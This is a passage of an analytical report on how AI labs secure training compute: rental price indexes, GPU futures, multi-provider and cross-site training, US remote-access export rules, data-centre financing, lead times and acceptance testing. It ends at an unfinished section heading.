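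Advertised prices can also differ from what customers pay. Cloud companies usually keep an on-demand price fixed for months before changing it, so a lack of free machines is often an earlier sign of a shortage than a higher price. Large customers negotiate in private, and SemiAnalysis warns that public prices often change only after contract prices have moved. Its H100 index instead uses a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies about one-year contracts. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes another of the company's indexes, an hourly one that combines prices from clouds and marketplaces with contract surveys. The two indexes can move differently.

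Even completed deals vary widely in price, because buyers and sellers can't see what others paid. *What does a B300 cost?*, from computedesk, reports that B300 prices in the first months of trading were about as scattered as B200 prices had been at the same stage. A few unusual deals can therefore move the average without any change in the wider market.

A lab should use the index closest to the contract it is considering. To calculate the break-even point, it needs a quote for the long contract and a short-term price for a cluster of the same size and network quality. The marketplace price for renting a single GPU may be far below the per-GPU price of 10,000 connected chips, and dividing the long-term quote by it would make the long contract look worse than it is.

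### Hedging the price

A futures contract could protect a lab from rising rents without tying it to one provider. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the exchange operator CME planned to launch two such contracts on 5 October 2026, based on rental indexes for the H100 and B200 from the data company Silicon Data. Each contract represents one month's rent for one chip, according to 金融界's *芝商所(CME.US)计划于10月5日推出算力期货 开辟对冲AI风险新途径* (2026).

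Suppose a lab expects to rent 1,000 B200s for a month next spring and buys 1,000 futures contracts at $9.50 per GPU-hour. If the index rises to $11.50, the lab pays about $1.46 million more in rent and makes the same amount on the futures. If the index falls, the lab loses money on the futures but saves on rent. A cloud company worried about falling rents would sell futures instead.

The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have the US regulator's approval in time for the October launch. Other exchanges are interested in the same market, and *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) describes several of them forming partnerships with index providers.

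Even if approved, futures would suit some labs much better than others. They protect a lab only to the extent that the index tracks the price the lab pays, and in November the indexes didn't even track each other. GPU futures are also harder to price than oil futures. A trader who expects oil to be more expensive in six months can buy it now and store it, which ties the futures price to today's price. An unused GPU-hour can't be stored (杨, *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*), so the two prices aren't tied together in this way for GPUs.

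Futures also pay out in money, not chips, so a lab that buys them still has to find a cluster. The example run would need more than half a million of these contracts to cover its 132,000 chips for 125 days. For a run of that size, only a long fixed-price contract, of these tools, secures both the price and the capacity. A smaller lab can fix its price by booking a block, though usually only a couple of months ahead.

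## Spreading work across several providers and kinds of chip

A lab can rent all its computing capacity from one provider or divide it among several, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. Labs can easily spread customer serving and separate experiments across sites, but spreading a final training run is much harder.

### Reasons to use several providers

The largest labs need more chips than one provider is likely to deliver in time. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. That is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025. Amazon was its main provider, but Anthropic also signed for several gigawatts of Google's TPUs that month, with the first due in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

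OpenAI is adding providers too. In November it agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years from TensorWave, a neocloud (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out accelerators). The first capacity should come online in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028 (Dina 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). The total is about twice the power of the 100-day example run, but TensorWave will spread it over several US sites, so there may be no single cluster large enough for that run.

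A second provider also protects a lab if the first one fails or wants its chips back. Anthropic's SpaceX capacity could end in spring 2027, and Cape Fear Advisors points out that much of the capacity meant to replace it won't have arrived by then. But other providers can help only if they have spare capacity. If a lab serves customers equally from three providers and one fails, the work at each of the other two rises by half, so the lab can normally use only two-thirds of its capacity at each provider for customers. It can run experiments on the remaining third, as long as it can pause them quickly.

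Having a choice of chips can also lower the price a lab pays. According to *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* (Liang, 2026), Anthropic's use of several platforms makes it harder for Nvidia to keep its prices high. A lab has the most bargaining power when its software already runs well on the alternative chips. Otherwise, the supplier can see that the lab would need months to switch. Committing to minimum payments also weakens the lab's position, because it can then take only new business elsewhere.

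### What another provider costs

Each new kind of chip needs its own software, tests and specialists. Anthropic has built software, described in its prospectus as a "proprietary orchestration layer", that assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across its cloud providers. Forlini reports that it took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic says it lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier, but hasn't published the savings.

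The effort is easier to justify for a large lab. If another chip costs 20% less per unit of peak speed, using it would save $238 million on the $1.19 billion example run, enough to pay 476 engineers for a year at $500,000 each. On a single Amazon block costing $11.6 million, the same discount would save about $2.3 million, enough to pay fewer than five. The saving also depends on utilisation. If the lab reaches 40% on its present chip and only 32% on the cheaper one, the saving disappears.

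Adding another provider of the same chip takes much less work, but the lab still has to set up separate accounts, security, storage and monitoring, and move its data. The example run's 167 trillion tokens take up about 670 terabytes at four bytes per token, which would take about six days to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A finished model with one trillion parameters takes up only about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, so the lab can copy it over the same connection in less than half an hour. Cloud companies often charge for data that leaves their network, so a lab that plans to move large datasets regularly should negotiate that price before it signs.

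### Work that divides easily

Once a lab has trained a model, it can run complete copies in many places. Each customer's request goes to one copy, which can answer it without communicating with the others. Independent experiments are just as easy to split up. A lab comparing 20 small models can train ten with one provider and ten with another. It should make close comparisons on the same kind of chip, though, because small differences in arithmetic can affect the results.

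Reinforcement learning falls in between. About 80% of the GPUs in Reflection AI's main campaign were generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is similar to serving customers. A lab could put those chips at another site if it sent them the updated model often enough. Copying a 2-terabyte model takes under three minutes at 100 gigabits per second. If copying takes too long, the attempts come from an outdated version of the model and are less useful for training.

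### Why ten clusters are not one large cluster

A lab with ten separate clusters of 10,000 chips can train ten models at once, each with a tenth of the total compute. To train one model with all 100,000 chips, it has to combine the model updates computed on each cluster.

In ordinary training, all the copies of the model average their changes at every step. For a model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, a site has to send 2 terabytes and receive 2 terabytes per step. If a step takes five seconds, the connection needs to carry about 3,200 gigabits per second in each direction.

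Distance is a bigger problem for chips that share one copy of the model, because they exchange data many times within each step. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, so 400 exchanges over that distance, one after another, would add two seconds to a step. A lab training across sites therefore keeps each copy at a single site, much as Meta keeps each copy inside one building.

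A company with its own fibre can provide that much bandwidth. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a 1,000-kilometre fibre connection and found that one wavelength of light could carry about 52 billion 16-bit values per second. Four wavelengths would be enough for the trillion-parameter example, and a fibre can carry dozens. But a lab that rents from two competing cloud companies may find that no such connection exists between their sites. Another difficulty is that all the sites have to wait if the link fails.

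Google and OpenAI have nevertheless trained frontier models this way. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training across groups of 8,960 TPUs in several data centres, exchanging data at every step. At the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, OpenAI staff said they had trained it in several data centres at once. The capacity of one site is therefore not a hard limit on the size of a run, but neither company published a comparison with the same run at a single site.

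### Exchanging updates less often

A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, then calculates how much its parameters have changed. A central computer averages these changes, uses the result to update a shared model, and sends the update back. Exchanging updates once every 24 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic 24-fold.

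The exchange would still cause a burst of traffic every 24 steps. A later version avoids this by dividing the model into pieces and sending a different piece at each step, while training continues. Sites can also round the values they send. The table shows the traffic for the trillion-parameter model with five-second steps.

| How the sites exchange updates | Average traffic in each direction, per site |
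|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per value | 3,200 gigabits per second |
| Every 24 steps, 16 bits per value | 133 gigabits per second |
| Every 24 steps, 5 bits per value | 42 gigabits per second |

Careless rounding can damage the model. In Reddy's simulations of a tiny model with 22,000 parameters, 5-bit updates raised the final error by about 0.4% and 4-bit updates by 1.8%. Over a run 16 times as long, the 4-bit errors accumulated and made the result 86% worse. The penalty disappeared when the central computer applied the same rounded update that it sent to the sites, which kept all the copies synchronized. The model is far too small to determine how many bits a frontier run needs, but the results show that a short test can miss an error that grows.

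The most detailed recent results come from Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which divides the chips into groups that never have to wait for all the others. The central computer waits for a minimum number of groups, allows a little extra time for late ones, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. The table compares this method, using eight groups, with ordinary training. The scores are averages over several tests of text and image understanding, and the second model is a mixture of experts.

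| Model and simulated failures | Method | Productive time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, no failures | Ordinary | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| 5 billion parameters, no failures | Decoupled DiLoCo | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| 5 billion parameters, failures as on 1.2 million chips | Ordinary | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| 5 billion parameters, failures as on 1.2 million chips | Decoupled DiLoCo | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |
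| 2.8 billion active parameters, no failures | Ordinary | 100% | 68.4 | 54.9 |
| 2.8 billion active parameters, no failures | Decoupled DiLoCo | 100% | 67.9 | 55.1 |

The models come out about equally good, and the method needs roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. Douillard and colleagues also matched ordinary training with a 9-billion-parameter model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions, over connections of only 2–5 gigabits per second, which again matched training at one site. A trillion-parameter model has 83 times as many values to send as that one, so it would need much faster connections or much less frequent exchanges.

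*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that the savings reduce how well the sites' work combines, although it also cites earlier research in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training with the same compute. The small scale of the tests is a bigger reason for caution. Training the 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/33,000 of the compute in the example run. Google simulated the failures that 1.2 million chips would have, but ran the tests on thousands of chips.

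Google's method could also make short-term capacity more useful. In one test, a run had four groups of chips throughout and up to 16 for part of the time. It finished in 62% of the usual time, almost exactly as if the extra chips had lost no efficiency, while ordinary training took 80%. A lab could use the method to add chips that a provider might take back during the run, but only if the groups it could count on were enough to finish by an acceptable date.

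### Moving between Nvidia, TPU and Trainium chips

A model's parameters are just numbers, so a lab can copy them from one kind of chip to another. Most of the work is in the software that uses them. Engineers usually have to:

- replace or rewrite the small programs that do the heaviest arithmetic, because code tuned for Nvidia's GPUs doesn't run on TPUs or Trainium
- change how they split the model, to suit the way the new chips are grouped and connected
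- convert saved checkpoints to the new split, and confirm that training continues normally from them
- compare the results with those on the old chip, then measure utilisation at a realistic scale

Tools that translate the same model code for different chips reduce this work, but they can introduce faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such faults from August and September 2025. It covers serving models to customers rather than training them, but is unusually specific about how faults differ between platforms.

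The first fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. At the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's systems. The peak on Amazon's Bedrock service was 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests. It reached about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but customers who used Claude through Google hardly noticed it.

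The other two faults came from Anthropic's TPU servers. The second was a wrong setting that sometimes made Claude produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The third was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs, and took engineers much longer to understand.

Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then choosing one. Anthropic's code did this calculation with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some parts to 32 bits to make them faster. The parts could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the choices. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second error, in a shortcut for finding the most probable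 tokens. The shortcut gave wrong results only with certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests, and turning on debugging tools could make the error appear or disappear. The engineers replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly slower.

Anthropic concluded that every change to its infrastructure needs testing on all its platforms. Its usual tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A similar error in a training run could be harder to find, because it might make the model slightly worse without producing anything as obvious as a Thai word. A lab moving a training run should train the same small model on both kinds of chip with the same data and check that both copies improve at the same rate.

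Different chips can also work on the same training run, at least within one family. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of TPU, with the slowest groups of chips running 18% slower than the fastest. When every group waited for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Letting groups continue without waiting raised that share to 100%, but the model's image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Giving late groups a little extra time brought the score back to 37.0 with no loss of speed. Combining TPUs with Nvidia chips would add differences in software and arithmetic that this test didn't include.

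### US limits on renting to Chinese companies

Some labs also face legal limits on which providers they can use. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent US chips in another country even if it couldn't import them. US officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

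A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, says its rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A B200 counts as 36,000 units and an H100 as about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 333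 B200s or 758 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 333 B200s could perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. A company can't easily avoid the limit by spreading its work across data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres count together if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Sites that train one model together would probably meet that description.

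Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. A lab headquartered outside the US that wants to rent in one of those countries should therefore ask whether the chips are already there.

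The rule matters a great deal to Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the company's search for chips in Europe. Moonshot mainly wanted to serve customers but also asked about training clusters, according to *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

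After BIS announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $6 per GPU-hour, that sum would rent about 2,850 B200s for a year or 950 for three years, both well above the limit.

Moonshot now expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It hasn't yet lost all of that access. Chinese labs also face delays for reasons other than chips. The same article reports that Z.AI, a rival of Moonshot, is late with its next model partly because US companies have made it harder to train on their models' answers.

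### Assigning each kind of work to a provider

A lab should place its final training run first, because few providers can supply a large enough cluster. The lab can then fit more flexible work around that run.

| Work | What it needs most | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | One large cluster with fast links, for the whole run | One provider, on the chip with the lowest measured cost per useful FLOP |
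| Rehearsals for that run | The same chips, network and software | The same cluster, or part of it |
| Reinforcement learning attempts | Frequent copies of the updated model | The same site, or another with a fast connection |
| Small, independent experiments | Low price | Whichever provider has spare capacity, including on short notice |
| Serving customers | Reliability and low cost per answer | At least two providers, with tested software on each |

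A lab can run experiments and serve customer requests on capacity that a provider may take back, because the lab can move this work elsewhere. It should practise these moves, because a backup provider is of little use if the software there is months out of date.

If no provider has a large enough cluster, the lab has to choose between a longer run at one site and a shorter one across two. Suppose it can get two clusters of about 64,500 B200s each. Before any allowance for failures, the 10²⁷ FLOP example would take 200 days on one cluster and 100 days on both, or 125 days if training across sites wasted 20% of the chips' work. Finishing 75 days sooner is worth a lot, but a lab that has never trained across sites would be risking more than a billion dollars of computing on an untested method. It should first train a smaller model across the same two clusters, and start the final run at a single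 site if that test fails.

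## From a signed contract to a working cluster

After a lab signs for capacity, the provider may still have to borrow money, finish a building, connect power and install the chips. How long this takes depends mostly on how much of the work the provider had done before signing. SpaceX already had a data centre running and expected to hand it to Anthropic within about 30 days. OpenAI's main site in Abilene, Texas, took about two years from the start of construction to reach half its planned capacity.

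### The stages and what can overlap

| Stage | What it needs first | What can go on at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | Usually a customer's signed commitment | Permits and early site work |
| Site and permits | Land | Financing |
| Power | A grid connection, or permits for generators on the site | Construction |
| Building | Money and permits | Chip production |
| Chip order | A choice of chip and the money to pay for it | Construction and power |
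| Installation | A finished hall with power and cooling | Construction of later halls |
| Network tests | Every rack in the tranche | Installation of the next tranche |
| Acceptance and handover | Passed tests | Installation of the next tranche |

Large sites go through these stages one building at a time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) follows seven US sites in Stargate, the data centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. At the Abilene site, an estimated four of the eight buildings were running in April 2026 while work continued on the rest. Each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, so the 132,000-chip example run would fit in three of them. A lab can therefore start a very large run well before the campus is ready, as long as the finished buildings have fast links between them. OpenAI trained the model that Oracle calls Astra-6 at Abilene before the campus was complete.

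Getting power is probably the slowest stage at most new sites. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn gas to generate power on site and avoid the long wait for a grid connection. Epoch AI expects this to save time but make the sites more expensive. Developers would have little reason to pay extra if the buildings or the chips were going to be late anyway.

The full network is tested last because the test needs every chip in place. News reports often give the date of an earlier stage. The developer of the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, promised its first building for late 2026, but Epoch AI notes that this is when the tenant receives the building, not when the data centre is fully operational.

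### How providers borrow against a lab's promise to pay

Few providers can pay for a gigawatt of chips out of their own income, so they borrow against the rent a lab has promised. The best-documented case is the roughly $35 billion of debt behind Anthropic's TPU leases, described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years. A company created only for this deal borrows the money, buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic and repays the lenders from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

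Anthropic has only a short track record for lenders to judge, so Broadcom guarantees most of the debt, with its exposure limited to $29 billion. Broadcom developed the chips with Google and profits from selling them.

| Class of debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

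The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's guarantee could be saving at most that much on the A2 debt, because the A2 lenders also get repaid first.

The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages, averaging $2.2 billion each, as the racks arrive. This protects them because the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize. It also saves the borrower interest, since borrowing $2.2 billion a month too early at 5.75% would cost about $10 million. But the later racks then depend on the earlier ones arriving on time.

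Separate loans finance the buildings. Anthropic will use five sites that Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents from project companies. Those companies have borrowed $15.2 billion in total.

| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
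| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

Using five developers lets Anthropic build in parallel on sites that already have power connections and permits. The debt on the chips is as much as $34.5 million per megawatt, about three times the average for the buildings.

At Lake Mariner, Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The promise takes effect only when a building's lease begins, so it doesn't protect lenders if construction runs late, and TeraWulf has to pay to finish the work. The debt carries 7.75% interest despite Google's support, and Epoch AI suspects the risk of delays is one reason for the rate.

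Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay its quarterly chip rent with notes, or IOUs, instead of cash, up to $42 billion in total. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At the lower rate, a $1 billion rent payment would grow to about $1.09 billion after a year. Anthropic can therefore take delivery of chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, but the notes carry a higher interest rate than even the B lenders charge.

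A young provider can also rely on a bank's creditworthiness. Volta, a seven-month-old company that will supply Anthropic in Europe, has a $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan, according to Forkast. Such a letter commits the bank to pay if its customer doesn't.

Oracle is large enough to raise money in its own name. In November it raised $20 billion for its OpenAI contract by borrowing and issuing new shares, and Dina reports that its funding also includes credit from its suppliers. Oracle doesn't expect to take in more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 financial year, a half that begins in December 2027. Until then, OpenAI's sites depend on Oracle having already raised enough money. Oracle says it has, and that any further talks with suppliers are optional.

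### How tighter credit delays capacity

In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

The next deal was much harder to close. Anthropic signed with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs on 6 April. By 21 August, Broadcom was in talks to borrow more than $60 billion for chips for Anthropic and others, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic was offering Blackstone, an investment firm, a total return of more than 10% to help finance about 1.5 gigawatts. The riskiest debt in the June deal paid 8.5%, although a total return can include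 more than interest.

Some of the banks then considered pulling out because they thought the pay was too low for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the last weekend negotiating with them and agreed to higher interest and a stronger guarantee, according to The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by 董 in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must pay the difference between 72.5% of the lease payments still owed and the racks' sale price. If $40 billion were still owed and the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion.

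The lenders announced the $63 billion deal on 26 October, with deliveries due to start in 2027 (KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*). Arranging the money took 203 days, about three-quarters of the time between the April signature and the start of 2027. A few more months of negotiation could easily have delayed the first chips.

Smaller providers have less room to negotiate. Morgan Stanley struggled to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, one of Anthropic's suppliers, even after roughly doubling the yield. A provider in that position has to pay more, find a guarantor or delay its chip order, and if it delays, it can also lose its place in the chipmaker's queue.

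According to Cape Fear Advisors, this risk is covered by the warning to investors about late or undelivered capacity that Anthropic added to its filing on 2 November. The day before the $63 billion deal, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres. The deal shows that he was exaggerating in the case of a customer like Anthropic with a guarantor like Broadcom, though he may have been close to the truth for a neocloud without a guarantor.

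The credit rating agency Moody's also warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it guaranteed several such deals in a short time. The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of their loans as bonds, possibly in the first quarter of 2027. They have already capped the interest rate on the loans, so if rates rise before the sale, the banks would bear the loss, and the next lab would probably find it harder to borrow from them. The evidence for the largest labs still supports Epoch AI's conclusion, but by a smaller margin than in August.

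### Observed lead times

Times in the table run from the signing or announcement of each contract, or from the start of construction for the Stargate sites. The capacity was in place by the dates marked "achieved". All other dates are plans or projections.

| Capacity | Starting point | State at the start | First capacity | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX for Anthropic, as agreed by June | May 2026 | Running | 1 month, planned | At most 5 months, achieved |
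| Amazon for Anthropic | April 2026 | Probably well advanced | 3 months, planned | 8 months for nearly 1 GW, planned |
| Amazon for OpenAI | November 2025 | Not disclosed | – | 14 months, planned |
| TPUs at Fluidstack sites | November 2025 | New construction | At most 9 months, achieved | 20 months or more, planned |
| Google and Broadcom for Anthropic | April 2026 | New capacity | 9 months or more, planned | Up to 69 months, planned |
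| TeraWulf's Kentucky site for Anthropic | July 2026 | New capacity | 6 months or more, planned | Up to 29 months, planned |
| Abilene | Spring 2024 | New construction | At most 20 months, achieved | 27 months projected, unfinished after 30 |
| Shackelford County | Summer 2025 | New construction | About 16 months, planned | 39 months, projected |
| New Mexico | Late 2025 | New construction | 26 months or more, planned | 36 months, projected |

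The SpaceX date is an inference. The full fee in the June version of the agreements comes to $3.75 billion a quarter. Anthropic apparently paid SpaceX more than that for the third quarter, $5.03 billion, so SpaceX had almost certainly delivered all the capacity covered by that version by the end of September. The reduced fee ended after June, which suggests that most of the capacity was ready within about two months.

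The Fluidstack racks also seem to have started on time. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led the loan, announced in June that deployment would begin in mid-2026, and by 12 August the first racks were going in. Amazon could promise Anthropic "meaningful compute in the next three months" (Anthropic) only because it had ordered the chips and built the data halls well before April.

The capacity in a large contract can take years to arrive in full. The April agreement with Google and Broadcom covers about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 through 2031, according to InterCapital's investor note. TeraWulf will deliver its roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky across 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The delivery that completes a lab's training cluster can therefore come a year or more after the first delivery and a year or more before the last.

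The table can't establish a typical delay, because most of its full-delivery dates are still in the future. It also leaves out deals that fell through before anyone announced them, so it probably makes providers look more reliable than they are.

### Delays and cancellations

The Stargate site in New Mexico, known as Project Jupiter, has the best-documented power problem. Oracle leases the site and is responsible for securing its power. In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer, a unit of the asset manager Blue Owl, a force majeure notice, which a company uses to excuse a delay caused by events outside its control. Local officials had held up permits for the project's power supply, according to *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* (Rao, 2026). The site will run on its own gas plants, so it doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, but it still needs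 those permits.

Oracle can't end the lease, but the force majeure notice lets it keep paying the lower rent set for the development period if the site isn't ready in 2028, according to a source quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Blue Owl earns 9% on about $3 billion of equity during development and expects about 11% afterwards. If both rates apply to the same sum, a year's delay would save Oracle only about $60 million in rent on that equity. OpenAI would lose far more, since a delay would hold up computing capacity that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects at about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, almost three times OpenAI's compute stock at the end of 2025. Oracle said on the day of the BNN Bloomberg report that the project was still on schedule.

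The delay at Abilene has been milder. In April, Epoch AI projected that the site would be complete by the end of September, but on 20 November Oracle was still calling it "nearly complete". OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand the site from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts and decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 megawatts, so the cancellation mainly changed who will get that computing power.

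Local opposition has affected several other sites:

- Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres. OpenAI and SoftBank had announced a site there, but by early 2026 satellite images showed only cleared land, and Epoch AI gives no completion date.
- Residents have opposed the Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan, although foundation work had begun by March.
- In Queensland, Australia, a 1.4-gigawatt campus leased to Anthropic received federal environmental clearance on 24 November. A Shell subsidiary, QGC, has asked the local council to hold the project until it protects QGC's gas operations, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026).

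The Queensland case shows why a single approval isn't enough. A lab should ask for a list of every permit a site needs and who can still object. The list matters more in places that have stopped granting new permits. Texas, for example, has a new moratorium on data centre approvals, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, though Oracle says its Shackelford campus already has all its permits.

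### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test decides whether the provider has delivered what the lab is paying for. A good one starts with single machines and works up to the full cluster:

- Each machine does heavy arithmetic for a day or two, to find chips that overheat, slow down or give wrong answers.
- Groups of machines exchange data, first in pairs and then all together, and the lab compares the speed with what the network should achieve.
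- All the machines read training data and save a checkpoint at the same time, which can overload storage that worked well for a few of them.
- The lab trains a real model on the full cluster for several days and deliberately switches off a machine to see how quickly training resumes.

The lab and the provider may disagree about the final training test. The lab cares most about utilisation, but low utilisation could be caused by the lab's own software, so the provider has good reason to refuse to guarantee it. A workable compromise is to base acceptance on network performance, storage performance and failure rates, measured with standard programs, and to use the training test to find faults that the provider has to fix.

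A three-day test of the example's 132,000 chips would cost about $29 million at $3 per GPU-hour and would be long enough to measure how often the cluster fails. At the rates from Meta's clusters, 100,000 chips would have between 144 and 240 failures in that time. A cluster of 1,000 chips would have one or two at the Llama 3 rate, so a lab would learn very little about its reliability from a three-day test. A smaller lab would do better to negotiate a right to replacements, or a refund for lost time, during the first few months.

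When capacity arrives in tranches, the lab should repeat the network test each time the cluster grows. Four tranches of 33,000 chips can each pass the test alone and still have a slow link between them. If the lab has accepted and started paying for each tranche separately, it may have little power to make the provider fix the link.

### Early signs of a slip

A provider's public statements are a poor warning of delays, as Oracle's response in New Mexico shows. A lab can ask for a contract that gives it monthly progress reports, copies of any delay notices and the right to visit the site. Outsiders have to rely on other evidence, some of which appears long before the delivery date.

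Satellite images can show whether a building is on schedule. At the Stargate sites in Shackelford and Milam Counties, Texas, workers were roofing the first building seven or eight months before its planned handover. Two buildings are too few for a firm rule, but a building with no walls six months before its planned handover is very likely to be late.

Public registers also give dates. The developer Galaxy has a campus in Texas, Helios, that serves CoreWeave. On 23 November 2026 it registered a new $1.3 billion building there, due to be finished in June 2028, according to Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026). That schedule allows 19 months from registration for the building alone. If a provider promises a similar building within a year but hasn't yet registered it, a forecaster should assume a later date.

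Financing problems often show up earlier still. A provider that has signed a customer but not a lender is at least several months from ordering chips, unless it can pay for them itself. If a loan pays out in stages, a missed payout means a batch of racks will probably be late. Racks in storage are a sign that the building or its power is behind schedule.

Power figures in old and new plans may not measure the same thing. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* (2025) lists the Shackelford County site at 1.4 gigawatts, which covers only IT power. Epoch AI lists it at 2.0 gigawatts, which includes cooling, so the higher figure doesn't reflect growth in the site.

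### What a three-month delay costs

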